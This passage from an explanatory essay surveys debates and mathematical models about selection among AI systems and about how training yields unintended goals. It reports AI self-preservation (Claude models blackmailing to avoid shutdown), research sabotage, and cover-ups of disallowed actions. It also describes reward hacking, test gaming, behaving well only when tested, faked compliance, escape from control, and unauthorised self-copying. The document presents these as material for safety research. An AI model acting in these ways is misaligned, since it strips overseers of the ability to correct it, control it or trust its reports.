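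Boudry says domestication has usually involved many selectors. Countless medieval farmers, each with their own preferences, produced the crop varieties of their time without a central programme. He expects people who want different things from AI to select for different traits, which makes it less likely that all systems will become selfish. He accepts that some people will breed AI for addictiveness or attack, and compares them to tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. He attributes the harm in such cases to human intentions, such as making a profit, and thinks calling the product "selfish" adds nothing to the explanation.

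That distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since a government can tax or prosecute a tobacco company, but it is less useful for predicting how much harm people will suffer. Diversity also offers limited protection if one line of self-copying systems could spread widely while all the others stayed under human control.

Müller and colleagues regard the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents modify their own code, as a step towards an open ecosystem. Boudry replies that an agent's chance of producing offspring depended largely on its scores on two sets of programming problems that people had chosen. He is right about who controlled reproduction, but the agent that cheated on its test for made-up tool use shows the limits of that control. Selecting agents by test score favours whatever behaviour scores well, including cheating.

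Boudry thinks some self-replicating AI will probably escape human control eventually, by accident or through malice, and that people would struggle to eradicate it. He predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a true catastrophe. Extinction would require an AI that improved itself so quickly that it defeated humanity before anyone could respond. The several species of large animals that humans wiped out in the late Pleistocene had nothing comparable to human intelligence to protect them, whereas people would be able to use domesticated AI systems to hunt down feral ones.

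This defence works only if the domesticated systems are about as capable as the feral ones and remain loyal, and the two sides disagree partly over whether both conditions would hold. The history of antivirus software is also limited evidence, since most computer viruses copy themselves without evolving.

### Testing, timing and precaution

On 2 July, Müller and colleagues replied with their point about judging systems only by outward behaviour, or phenotype. The failures this misses could be serious. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in every million tasks. Ten thousand tests would have about a 1% chance of revealing the failure. If customers then gave the system a hundred million tasks, it would fail about a hundred times.

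In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answered that breeders have nearly always worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. He granted that the method carries some risk, and he and Friederich had already noted that crop breeders sometimes reactivated a dormant gene and produced poisonous potatoes. However, a grower can discard a poisonous potato after a few people fall ill. Trial and error is tolerable when the errors are that small, but Müller and colleagues are worried about much larger ones.

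The parties also disagree about how close the danger is. The April paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals over a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. The reply explained that the comparison was about regulation, because people knew before the pandemic how animal viruses could reach humans and could have restricted those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all of them, and expects the routes to feral AI to be just as hard to foresee.

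Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have broken into other machines to make unauthorised copies. They don't attribute this to evolution, but the ability could allow an open ecosystem to begin. How long software has spent in the wild is a weak guide to how soon it could become dangerous, because learning and deliberate design can make evolution much faster.

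These arguments reflect a disagreement about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. It holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They go further than this principle and consider it unacceptable to plan for anything less than the worst outcome in the range of expert opinion, which includes the possible collapse of society.

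Boudry objects that precaution can also cause deaths. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. He has more sympathy for a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle", which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts for terrible and irreversible risks. If the warnings about AI are correct, Boudry says, even enormous benefits would not justify the risk.

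But Boudry doubts that technical experts are well placed to issue such warnings. He argues that judging what a superintelligence would want requires the understanding of goals developed in biology and psychology, and he denies that current systems have goals in that sense. His doubt about expertise is an odd reply to this paper, since two of its three authors are evolutionary biologists.

Boudry's examples count against the stronger rule, which requires planning for the worst outcome that any expert thinks possible, regardless of how likely that outcome is or what it would cost to prevent. Most of them don't count against the Rio wording, because it asks only for cost-effective measures.

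The dispute does not affect the case for some policies. Both sides accept that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision would be gravely dangerous, and both want to prevent self-replicating agents from spreading outside human control.

Boudry and Friederich add that an escaped AI clever enough to take control of its own reproduction might plan its successors with more foresight than any human breeder. They therefore suspect that natural selection is losing its importance on Earth. People would be no safer, since the AI would choose traits that suited its own purposes. Competition might also continue, because several groups of AI systems could each plan carefully and still be rivals, as companies are now.

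### What could keep selection under human control?

Müller and colleagues call for centralised human control over AI reproduction. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control must be "absolute and complete". They propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they no longer favour deception. Absolute control cannot be achieved while people can download capable models and run them on their own computers. It would also give great power to whoever exercised it.

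Partial control could still be useful. While people do the copying, imperfect control mainly favours systems that look good in tests, and developers can improve a bad test before the next version. If systems copied themselves, imperfect control would favour those that avoided detection, and a few survivors could rebuild the whole population. The comparison with antibiotics therefore fits best after systems escape, so preventing escape is especially valuable.

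A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would sacrifice much less than central control of all AI, since most useful products don't need to copy themselves without permission. Boudry endorses such a ban despite his doubts about the precautionary principle. The ban would not stop accidents or determined criminals, but it could make releases rarer and give defenders more time. It would not prevent harmful traits from spreading through ordinary sales.

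Regulators would also need a way to recognise a system that could start evolving. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for five properties:

- The system can launch new instances without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- It has some means of producing variants, such as rewriting itself or merging with other models.
- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at evading controls.
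- It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser, cloud computing account or robot.

Developers of high-impact agents would keep records of each agent's lineage, including changes to its prompts, memories, tools and model components. They could not release an agent that acquired its own cloud computing or deployed itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions.

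The proposal is more practical than a demand for perfect control, but it needs numerical thresholds. Many ordinary AI products have memories, tools and commercial competitors, so they already show several of the five properties to some degree. The ability to launch new instances without human help is a better criterion for separating dangerous cases from routine ones than exposure to market selection. Records and signatures would constrain only those who used them, and a criminal who modified a downloaded model could omit both.

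Hendrycks concentrates on changing what selection rewards. He groups his remedies under objectives, internal safety and institutions. Objectives are the rewards and punishments that shape an AI during training, and they can backfire. Hendrycks tells the story of a dog in Paris that was given a steak in 1908 for rescuing a child from the Seine. The dog kept rescuing children and getting steaks until people realised that it was pushing them in.

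Punishment has its own problems, which *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines mathematically. In its model, humans restrict the copying of AI systems they judge to be self-directed, meaning that the systems put everything into their own replication and nothing into helping people. A system can remain self-directed and risk the penalty, comply by really helping people, fake helpfulness, or escape to computers beyond human control. In one example, really helping leaves it with 10% fewer copies, faking with 15% fewer, and escaping with 20% fewer. Faking and escaping avoid the penalty completely.

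Evaluators in the example misjudge 10% of the systems of each type. If the penalty removes a fraction *π* of a system's copies, self-directed systems keep an average share of 1 − 0.9*π* of their copies, and compliant systems keep 0.9(1 − 0.1*π*). The table gives these shares.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping | Fastest-growing type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
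| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Faking |

Compliance spreads fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, systems do better by staying self-directed and accepting the punishment. Above it, compliant systems lose so much from mistaken punishments that systems that fake compliance overtake them.

Better evaluation would widen the range of penalties that favour compliance. If evaluators misjudged only 5% of systems, compliance would beat both faking and escape even under the harshest penalty, but if they misjudged 30%, no penalty would favour compliance. In the example, faking also takes more effort than helping. If it took less, faking would beat compliance at every level of punishment.

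Hendrycks's second group of remedies, internal safety, could reduce such errors. Researchers would study a system's inner processes and plans, and would build in something like a conscience that could block harmful actions. This addresses the problem of judging AI by its behaviour more directly than any other remedy here, but developers cannot yet reliably read a large model's plans. The third group, institutions, would include human regulators and coalitions of AI systems that restrain any member that exploits others.

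Hendrycks recommends combining these methods so that one makes up for the weaknesses of another. That works best when the methods have different weaknesses. But an AI that was good at deceiving people might get past the training rewards, the tests and the regulators in the same way.

Even successful control over copying might not last. Lo and Zhao consider what happens if restrictions on copying end and people then help all AI systems equally, whether or not the systems help people. If helping people reduces the number of copies a system makes by 5% in each generation, then after 50 generations the ratio of fully helpful systems to self-directed ones falls to about 8% of its starting value. In the model, helpful behaviour persists after control ends only if people can still tell which systems help them and give those systems enough of an advantage to make up for this loss.

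## What do mathematical models of selection among AI systems show?

Soon after Hendrycks published his paper in 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that it reached extreme conclusions without a formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics have many such models. Cowen wanted any model to reflect that people will, at least at first, copy the AI systems that please them, and that people can use contracts to make what an AI receives depend on how well it serves them. Researchers have since built several models of selection among AI systems. In these models, whether harmful systems spread depends heavily on what people can detect and reward.

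### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

Suppose *z* is a measurable trait of AI systems, such as how often they flatter their users, and *f* is a system's fitness. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, splits the change in the average of *z* from one generation to the next into two parts:

change in mean *z* = Cov(*f*, *z*) / mean *f* + mean of (*z*′ − *z*).

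Here *z*′ is the average value of the trait among a system's successors, and the last mean weights each system by its number of successors.

The term with the covariance is the selection term, which is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The transmission term measures how successors differ from the systems they came from. The equation follows from arithmetic and needs no assumptions about biology. A variant that makes up a share *x* of the population supplies a share *xf* / mean *f* of the next generation, and its successors have an average trait of *z*′. Multiplying each variant's *z*′ by its share of the next generation and adding the results gives the new average trait. Subtracting the old average leaves the two terms.

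Suppose customers' choices would raise the average rate of flattery by two percentage points per generation, but developers train each successor to flatter three points less than its predecessor. Average flattery then falls by one point per generation. Engineers' foresight, which Boudry and Friederich emphasise, can make the transmission term (here, the three-point reduction) large for AI, whereas domestication works through the selection term.

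Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, is the special case in which the trait is fitness itself and every successor is an exact copy. The transmission term is then zero, and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

change in mean *f* = Var(*f*) / mean *f*.

Variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness never falls. If half the systems leave one copy each and the other half leave three, mean fitness is 2 and its variance is 1. Mean fitness therefore rises by one half, to 2.5, in the next generation. But fitness counts only the copies a system leaves, so a population's mean fitness can rise while the population becomes worse for people.

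Mean fitness can fall when successors differ from their parents. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Harris (2026) gives a biological example called the survival of the flattest. Most mutations may severely harm the offspring of an extremely fit organism. A less fit organism whose offspring tolerate mutation can then outcompete it, as experiments with viruses have confirmed.

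### When deceptive systems have an advantage

A simple example with hypothetical numbers shows how fast a harmful trait could spread. Suppose 1% of AI systems deceive the people who evaluate them, and people therefore make 5% more copies of each deceptive system per generation than of each honest one. The ratio of deceptive to honest systems starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. Deceptive systems make up half the population after *t* generations, where 1.05ᵗ = 99, so *t* = log 99 / log 1.05, or about 94.

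If overseers find and remove a share *q* of the deceptive systems in each generation, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.05(1 − *q*) per generation. Deceptive systems then decline if *q* is greater than 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%.

| Deceptive systems removed per generation | Change in their ratio to honest systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | +5.0% | Half the population after about 94 generations |
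| 3% | +1.9% | Half the population after about 251 generations |
| 4.8% | About zero | They remain at about 1% |
| 10% | −5.5% | The ratio halves about every 12 generations |

Whether deception spreads depends on whether overseers remove deceptive systems fast enough to offset their copying advantage. If deception brought 50% more copies instead of 5%, overseers would have to remove a third of the deceptive systems in every generation. Wrongly removing honest systems raises the required rate. With the original 5% advantage, overseers who wrongly removed 2% of honest systems each generation would have to remove 6.7% of deceptive ones. Removal also favours the deceptive systems that are hardest to catch, so a detection rate that is high enough today may later be too low.

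The time this takes depends on what people or programs are copying. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao assume that one cycle of training and deployment takes three months to a year. At that pace, 94 generations would take 24 to 94 years, and developers would have many chances to notice the problem. Agents that copied their own prompts once a day would reach 94 generations in about three months.

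### AI systems that design their successors

Harris models a future in which AI systems design the next generation. Each program is a point on an endlessly branching tree, with branches leading to the successors it might design. Evolution never returns to an earlier program. A program's code determines how likely it is to propose each successor, but people set the program's fitness by deciding how much computing power to give its descendants.

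Fitness will not necessarily rise in this set-up. If every program designed only one successor, and each was slightly worse than the last, fitness could fall towards zero because people would have no better program to choose.

A program's success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies per generation over the very long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and its descendants have a fitness of 2. After three generations, A's line has grown by a factor of 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, while B's has grown by 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. After that, B's line doubles every generation while A's stays the same size, since B's lineage exponent is 2 and A's is 1. People who chose between the two by immediate performance would start with A, even though B's line ends up larger.

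Fitness does approach its maximum under a condition called η-locking, in which every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. If the fitness that programs can reach also has an upper limit, mean fitness approaches that limit, and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

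The proof compares two growth rates. Suppose the limit is 2, η is 10%, and the threshold is set a little below the limit, at 1.9. Eventually some program with a fitness above 1.9 appears, and its locked copies multiply by more than 1.9 in every generation. Programs at or below the threshold multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked programs above it lose at least a tenth of their successors to the locked group, so those that remain unlocked multiply by at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The locked programs above 1.9 therefore take over, and the same argument works for thresholds closer and closer to 2.

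A developer that always kept a working copy of its current model would come close to meeting the condition. But a locked copy must also stay as fit as it was at the start, and in practice it might become less useful as tasks changed or evaluators learned its tricks. The theorem also gives no timescale. High fitness does not guarantee safety either, even if fitter programs are usually more useful. Harris notes that if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, a small chance of producing one could outweigh the good done by all the others.

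### Selection for deception

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from an AI's real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators. A program's successors inherit its capability and deceptiveness independently. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, evolution drives both to their maximum.

Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 2. Because the two traits vary independently, some line of programs can eventually approach both limits, so the highest reachable total is 12. The earlier theorem implies that mean fitness approaches 12. Capability can supply at most 10, so deception must supply nearly 2. Rewarding capability heavily therefore does not prevent selection for deception, even if deception contributes much less to fitness.

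This conclusion assumes that the two traits are independent. If manipulating evaluators made an AI worse at designing capable successors, there might be no program that is both the most capable and the most deceptive. The population would then settle on whichever mix of the two traits brought the most resources, and that mix might include little deception.

Penalties would change the result too. If every kind of deception reduced an AI's fitness, honesty would give the highest fitness and selection in the model would favour it. But suppose crude lies reduce fitness by one unit, honesty leaves it unchanged, and a subtle kind of manipulation that evaluators miss raises it by half a unit. Selection would then favour the subtle manipulation. The result depends on which kind of deception raises fitness the most, not on how severely evaluators punish the average kind.

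*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies selection using tests that are only partly accurate. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score, which affects whether the model is chosen as a parent, and a true value, which does not. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm. About 35% of beliefs ended up deceptive when scores and true values were unrelated, compared with 25% expected at the start, and none did when scores and true values matched perfectly. More aggressive selection made the share of deceptive beliefs reach its final level sooner but made little difference to that level.

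In another version, Eicher drew 10% of the initial beliefs from a deceptive group, and about 32% of beliefs were deceptive at the end. This somewhat overstates the increase, because the final count can include harmful beliefs from the other groups. Deception fell significantly only when evaluators improved, tests changed over time and new beliefs kept entering the population. The simulated beliefs are pairs of numbers, so the results describe selection by imperfect tests and don't show how real language models lie.

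### The limits of objective scoring

Harris suggests basing reproduction on automatic, objective tests instead of human judgement. An AI would then gain nothing by charming or misleading a human evaluator, so selection for that kind of deception would disappear. Reward hacking would remain, because it doesn't require deceiving anyone. In reward hacking, an AI earns a high score without doing what the test was meant to measure, as the GenProg program did when it deleted the file of correct answers.

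Objective incentives can also change behaviour that nobody rewards or punishes. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of 20 language-model agents arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Each earned 100 units of currency per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of a successful agent's prompt. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and did not know how the market worked.

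One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and average accuracy there rose from 37% to 94%. The other charged agents for each token, or fragment of text, they produced and did not punish mistakes. Agents there came to write about half as much, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Agents that work through a problem in writing tend to solve it more often, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. In the Price equation, accuracy had a negative covariance with fitness, although the market did not penalize accuracy directly.

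Pilgrim and colleagues also removed agents at random in some populations to isolate the effect of rewriting the prompts. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though with ten runs this could have been chance. The rewriting therefore did not cause the decline in the market that charged for tokens. The experiment is one of the few direct demonstrations of selection among language-model agents, but the harm it produced was bad arithmetic, which customers would have stopped buying if they had checked the answers.

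Training an AI on an objective test can also undo good conduct it has already learned. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan and colleagues model a system that learns a rule from people who never reward breaking it. Developers then train the system in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, where an automatic scorer rewards only completed tasks and following the rule makes tasks harder to complete. The system counts how often each choice has been rewarded and divides its copies between the choices according to those counts.

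| Times people rewarded the rule | Sandbox rounds before half the copies break it | Rounds before a first violation is more likely than not, checking one copy per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

A hundred times more experience with people delays the reversal a hundredfold but the first violation less than tenfold. Violations come sooner in a large deployment. With 1,000 lessons from people and 100 copies under observation, a first violation becomes likely after about four rounds. A system that forgets older lessons is even more fragile. If each new lesson moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, seven sandbox rounds are enough to reverse any amount of earlier training. Developers could build in a prohibition that experience cannot change, but then experience could not correct the prohibition if it were mistaken. Real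 networks do not store experience as simple counts, so the exact numbers matter less than the gap between a first violation and a complete reversal.

### Would AI systems keep helping people?

Lo and Zhao offer a reason why selection might favour helpful AI even when helping slows its replication. Copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can disable them all. If people then restore the copies that helped them, helping protects a line of AI systems from being wiped out. The line grows fastest when some copies help people and the rest put all their resources into replicating.

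Suppose a common failure occurs with probability *p* in each generation, and helping costs a copy a fraction *c* of its resources. Let *h* be the systems' ability to restore themselves, divided by people's ability to restore them. If people restore only helpful copies and offer no other reward, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)*h*,

or zero if this is negative and one if it is greater than one. With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost, selection favours 20% helpful copies if the systems cannot restore themselves at all. The share drops to about 15% if they can do so a twentieth as well as people can, and to zero if they can do so about a fifth as well. Systems could therefore stop helping long before they became fully independent.

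People must also direct their help accurately. In the same example, even when systems depend entirely on people for restoration, helpfulness evolves only if people treat more than about 86% of copies correctly, restoring those that helped and leaving the rest. Benefits to humanity in general don't make helpfulness evolve, because if a helpful AI makes people richer and they spend the money on computers for every AI, its selfish rivals gain just as much without helping.

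Rewards in normal times work better, which supports Cowen's point about contracts. If people judge 90% of copies correctly and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, a reward equal to 12.5% of those resources makes complete helpfulness spread fastest.

Humans can also die out in the model while some AI systems are still helping them. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity increases human population growth, that self-directed activity reduces it, and that both effects grow as the amount of AI per person rises. If a unit of help does twice as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm, and these effects can grow without limit, human survival requires at least a third of AI activity to be helpful. When selection favours a helpful share of only 15%, and AI can outgrow humanity without human support, the human population falls towards zero.

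This result depends on the assumption that self-directed AI harms people, so it cannot explain why the harm would occur. Lo and Zhao also assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours, but in their simulations of what happens after human control ends, the adjustment took 12 to 45 human generations. If AI behaved helpfully soon after control ended, that would therefore be weak evidence that it would continue to do so.

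In the model, people are safer if AI systems need human help to recover from failures and the harm AI does has a limit. As the human population shrinks, fewer people are available to restore the systems, so each failure destroys more AI systems. AI then becomes too scarce to drive humanity extinct. This protection disappears once AI systems can maintain themselves.

Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 random combinations of parameter values, all with systems that could not restore themselves. Selection produced enough helpfulness for human survival in 2.4% of the combinations when people offered only restoration, and in 36.4% when people also offered a reward worth 20% of a copy's resources. The result is therefore very sensitive to whether people reward help directly. The percentages are not probabilities of survival, because nobody knows the real parameter values.

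*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from bargaining theory and the biology of mutualism, a relationship that benefits both partners. It argues that people lose their bargaining power as AI becomes more capable. The relationship then stays good for people only if AI stays aligned with them, which requires reliable sanctions against misaligned variants.

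*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. In a simplified version of its model, strengthening any reciprocal tie between people and AI never leaves either side worse off. But the proof assumes that neither side's growth directly harms the other, so it does not cover an AI that gains by taking resources people need.

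## How could an AI come to have goals its makers did not intend?

Selection can spread harmful behaviour among AI systems without goals, but the power-seeking account holds only if training gives some systems unintended goals. Training could do this because developers reward behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour on the training tasks.

### How training can go wrong

Reward misspecification occurs when the score used in training rewards something other than what the developers want. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) gives a well-known early example. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent earned the most points by driving in a circle, and it never finished the race, though it repeatedly crashed and caught fire.

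Some misspecified systems have harmed people. In 2019, researchers examined a healthcare screening system that developers had trained to predict the cost of a patient's care. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, the system rated them as less sick than white patients, even when they had more chronic illnesses.

Greater capability does not necessarily reduce the problem. Hadshar cites an experiment in which more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal when the reward was wrong, sometimes very suddenly. The agent that cheated on the Darwin Gödel Machine's test for made-up tool use in 2025 ran on a large language model, although the experiment changed the agent's code and not the model's weights.

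Goal misgeneralisation can occur even if the reward is correct. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were more chests than keys, so it always made sense to pick up another key, and training did not distinguish wanting keys from wanting to open chests. When the experimenters later provided more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

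The agent was still good at finding keys, so this differs from ordinary incompetence. Ngo and colleagues point out that better planning could make such an error worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

In 2023, Hadshar judged the evidence for goal misgeneralisation to be weak. All the examples came from demonstrations, and nobody could tell whether the agents had learned a goal or just a habit. A system that learns a badly wrong lesson also tends to be useless. One system learned that photographs of tumours with a ruler in them usually showed cancer, and a hospital would soon notice its mistakes on new patients.

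*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause of a related failure in large models. In a fictional scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of conversations, whereas the scenario let them use tools and act on their own. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the good behaviour had not fully carried over to this setting, and that the models fell back on expectations from the text they first learned to predict, which includes many science fiction stories about dangerous AI.

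Two results support this explanation. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In another experiment, researchers added descriptions of tools to some of the safety training tasks, and misbehaviour in the tests fell faster even though the tools were useless in those tasks. As with the key collector, good behaviour depended on conditions that resembled training. But outside those conditions the models seem to have been playing a familiar character, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of a lasting goal.

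The third route is training that rewards an AI for looking good to the people or programs that grade it. In a 2017 experiment, people watched a simulated claw through a camera and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Graders can penalise tricks like this once they notice them, but Ngo and colleagues warn that doing so also rewards subtler tricks that graders miss. In a 2001 experiment, even very simple programs, called digital organisms, evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during tests and resume it afterwards.

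This problem is harder to measure in large models. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A model that recognises tests might behave well only during them, so in a pre-release audit, an Anthropic team altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested.

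Graders may also see less of how newer models reach their answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions. We would expect such attempts if training rewarded appearances, but they could have other causes, such as imitation of people who hide their mistakes.

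### The analogy with human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use human evolution to argue that training an AI will give it goals its makers did not intend. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the argument widely known. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who wanted things that used to lead to descendants, such as sex and sweet food, rather than people whose main aim was to spread their genes. When people became clever enough to invent contraception and artificial sweeteners, they could enjoy sex without having children and sweet food without the calories.

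In the analogy, the training procedure stands for natural selection and a single AI stands for humanity. The selection account uses evolution differently, to describe competition among many AI systems. Training keeps whatever parameters score well, so an AI may come to want things that merely accompanied high scores. This might not become visible until the AI is capable enough to create situations that never arose in training. Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that the result would be hard to predict. Someone who knew only that selection favoured reproduction would have had little chance of foreseeing contraception.

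One objection to the analogy between evolution and AI training is that evolution shaped genes, which build brains that then do most of their learning during a person's life, whereas training directly adjusts the parameters that produce an AI's behaviour. Training may therefore have more in common with a child's upbringing than with evolution. Upbringing passes on values imperfectly, but it often works tolerably well.

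Developers who see a model pursuing the wrong thing can also change the reward and train it again. Evolution had no plan and could not make a similar correction when people began to use contraception. This advantage depends on developers finding the error before it does irreversible harm.

Another objection is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have made them want it and had to work through simpler desires. By contrast, a language model has processed millions of discussions of honesty, kindness and human welfare before anyone trains it to be helpful. Training might therefore only have to link the model's behaviour to ideas it already has. This seems the strongest of the objections, because having those ideas could make the intended goal easier to learn than a substitute. But the model also already has the idea of "what people approve of", and pursuing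 that would often earn the same rewards in training.

The human example is also less extreme than it first appears, because many people who use contraception still want children, and there are more than eight billion humans. Evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another. But it is a single case, so we can infer little from it about how often training would do the same or how large the gap would be. The key-collecting agent is better evidence that such gaps can arise in machine learning, though on a tiny scale.

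### Do AI systems have goals at all?

Boudry argues that the word "goal" means something very different for evolved creatures than for AI systems. Evolved creatures have lasting drives that apply in every context and are tied to a sense of self and a deep impulse to survive, whereas AI systems have narrow targets that depend on context. A chatbot, for example, does not grow restless when nobody is using it. Boudry sees no reason why greater intelligence alone would turn narrow targets into lasting drives.

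Ngo and colleagues use a less demanding definition, under which an AI has internally represented goals if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. Some systems come close to this by design. PlaNet, an agent from 2018, used one learned model to predict the results of possible actions and another to predict the reward from those results, then chose a promising sequence of actions. A large language model has no separate part for scoring outcomes. It could still represent outcomes and plans in its parameters, but Ngo and colleagues considered it an open question how much such models do this.

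The dispute is partly about whether describing an AI as having goals helps predict what it will do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defends this description on the grounds that people inside AI companies find it useful and predictive. Boudry agrees with Séb Krier of Google, who objects to the assumption that advanced abilities must come in a single entity with its own drives.

One reader of Boudry's essay replied that AI systems were only chatbots about a year earlier, but agents now pursue goals for around an hour at a time, and the length of the tasks they can complete is growing fast. An agent working on a long task has to remember its aim, notice when something has gone wrong and try another approach. It can do this without a sense of self, and doing it is enough to have a goal in the sense Ngo and colleagues use.

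An agent that can complete longer tasks will not necessarily keep pursuing its aim after a task is over. But people could give it an open-ended goal, such as increasing a company's profits until further notice. In one of the blackmail tests that Kutasov and colleagues describe, the instructions gave the model the goal of serving American interests. Some responses contained the argument that decommissioning would end the model's ability to serve that goal, so the model had to prevent it. The assigned goal was enough to produce this argument without an evolved drive to survive.

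Boudry's argument therefore counts more against the idea that an AI would develop ambitions on its own than against the idea that it would pursue an assigned goal in dangerous ways. The experiment with names gives him some support, since a creature with fixed drives would not change its behaviour so much when given a different name. An AI whose aims shifted in this way might struggle to carry out a plan over many months, though it could still do serious damage in a single episode.

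### How misaligned would an AI have to be?

Even if training gives AI systems unintended goals, most such goals might be harmless. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity. The power-seeking account requires a much more serious error, and Thorstad suggests two candidates.

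In catastrophic underweighting, an AI gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of success outweighs that harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that taking control from people would let an AI produce 1,000 extra units of something it values, such as medical discoveries. An AI with the intended values would count each unit as worth 1 and disempowerment as a loss of 1,000,000, so it would not take control.

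| AI's values | Value of the extra units | Value of disempowerment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | +1,000 | −1,000,000 | −999,000 |
| Slightly misaligned | +1,100 | −1,000,000 | −998,900 |
| Catastrophic underweighting | +1,000 | −500 | +500 |
| Rapid swamping | +2,000,000 | −1,000,000 | +1,000,000 |

Only the last two AIs would gain by taking control. The slightly misaligned one, which overvalues discoveries by 10%, still strongly prefers to leave people in charge.

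However, a small error in training can have large effects. Suppose a superintelligence could produce ten million extra units instead of 1,000. Even the AI in the first row would then gain by taking control, because ten million is more than the one million it would lose. Values that work well at an ordinary scale can produce swamping at a larger one. This would not happen if the value of extra units levelled off, say at 500,000 in total, or if the AI treated disempowering people as forbidden whatever the gain. Training on ordinary tasks reveals little about which of these patterns an AI has learned, because no ordinary task offers such a large gain.

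Thorstad accepts that some misalignment may arise and go undetected, but sees no good evidence that it will be this severe. The known examples of misgeneralisation are far less severe, and many involve very simple systems. He expects large errors to become less likely as AI systems learn from a wider range of situations, as he thinks happens with people. This argument is reasonable when new situations resemble those in training in relevant ways. But the chance to take control of the world is unlike anything in an AI's training, and developers cannot safely offer a real one as practice.

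### Does understanding human values lead an AI to adopt them?

Older warnings about AI often describe a machine that takes its instructions too literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives everyone several tumours, because that is the fastest way to test treatments.

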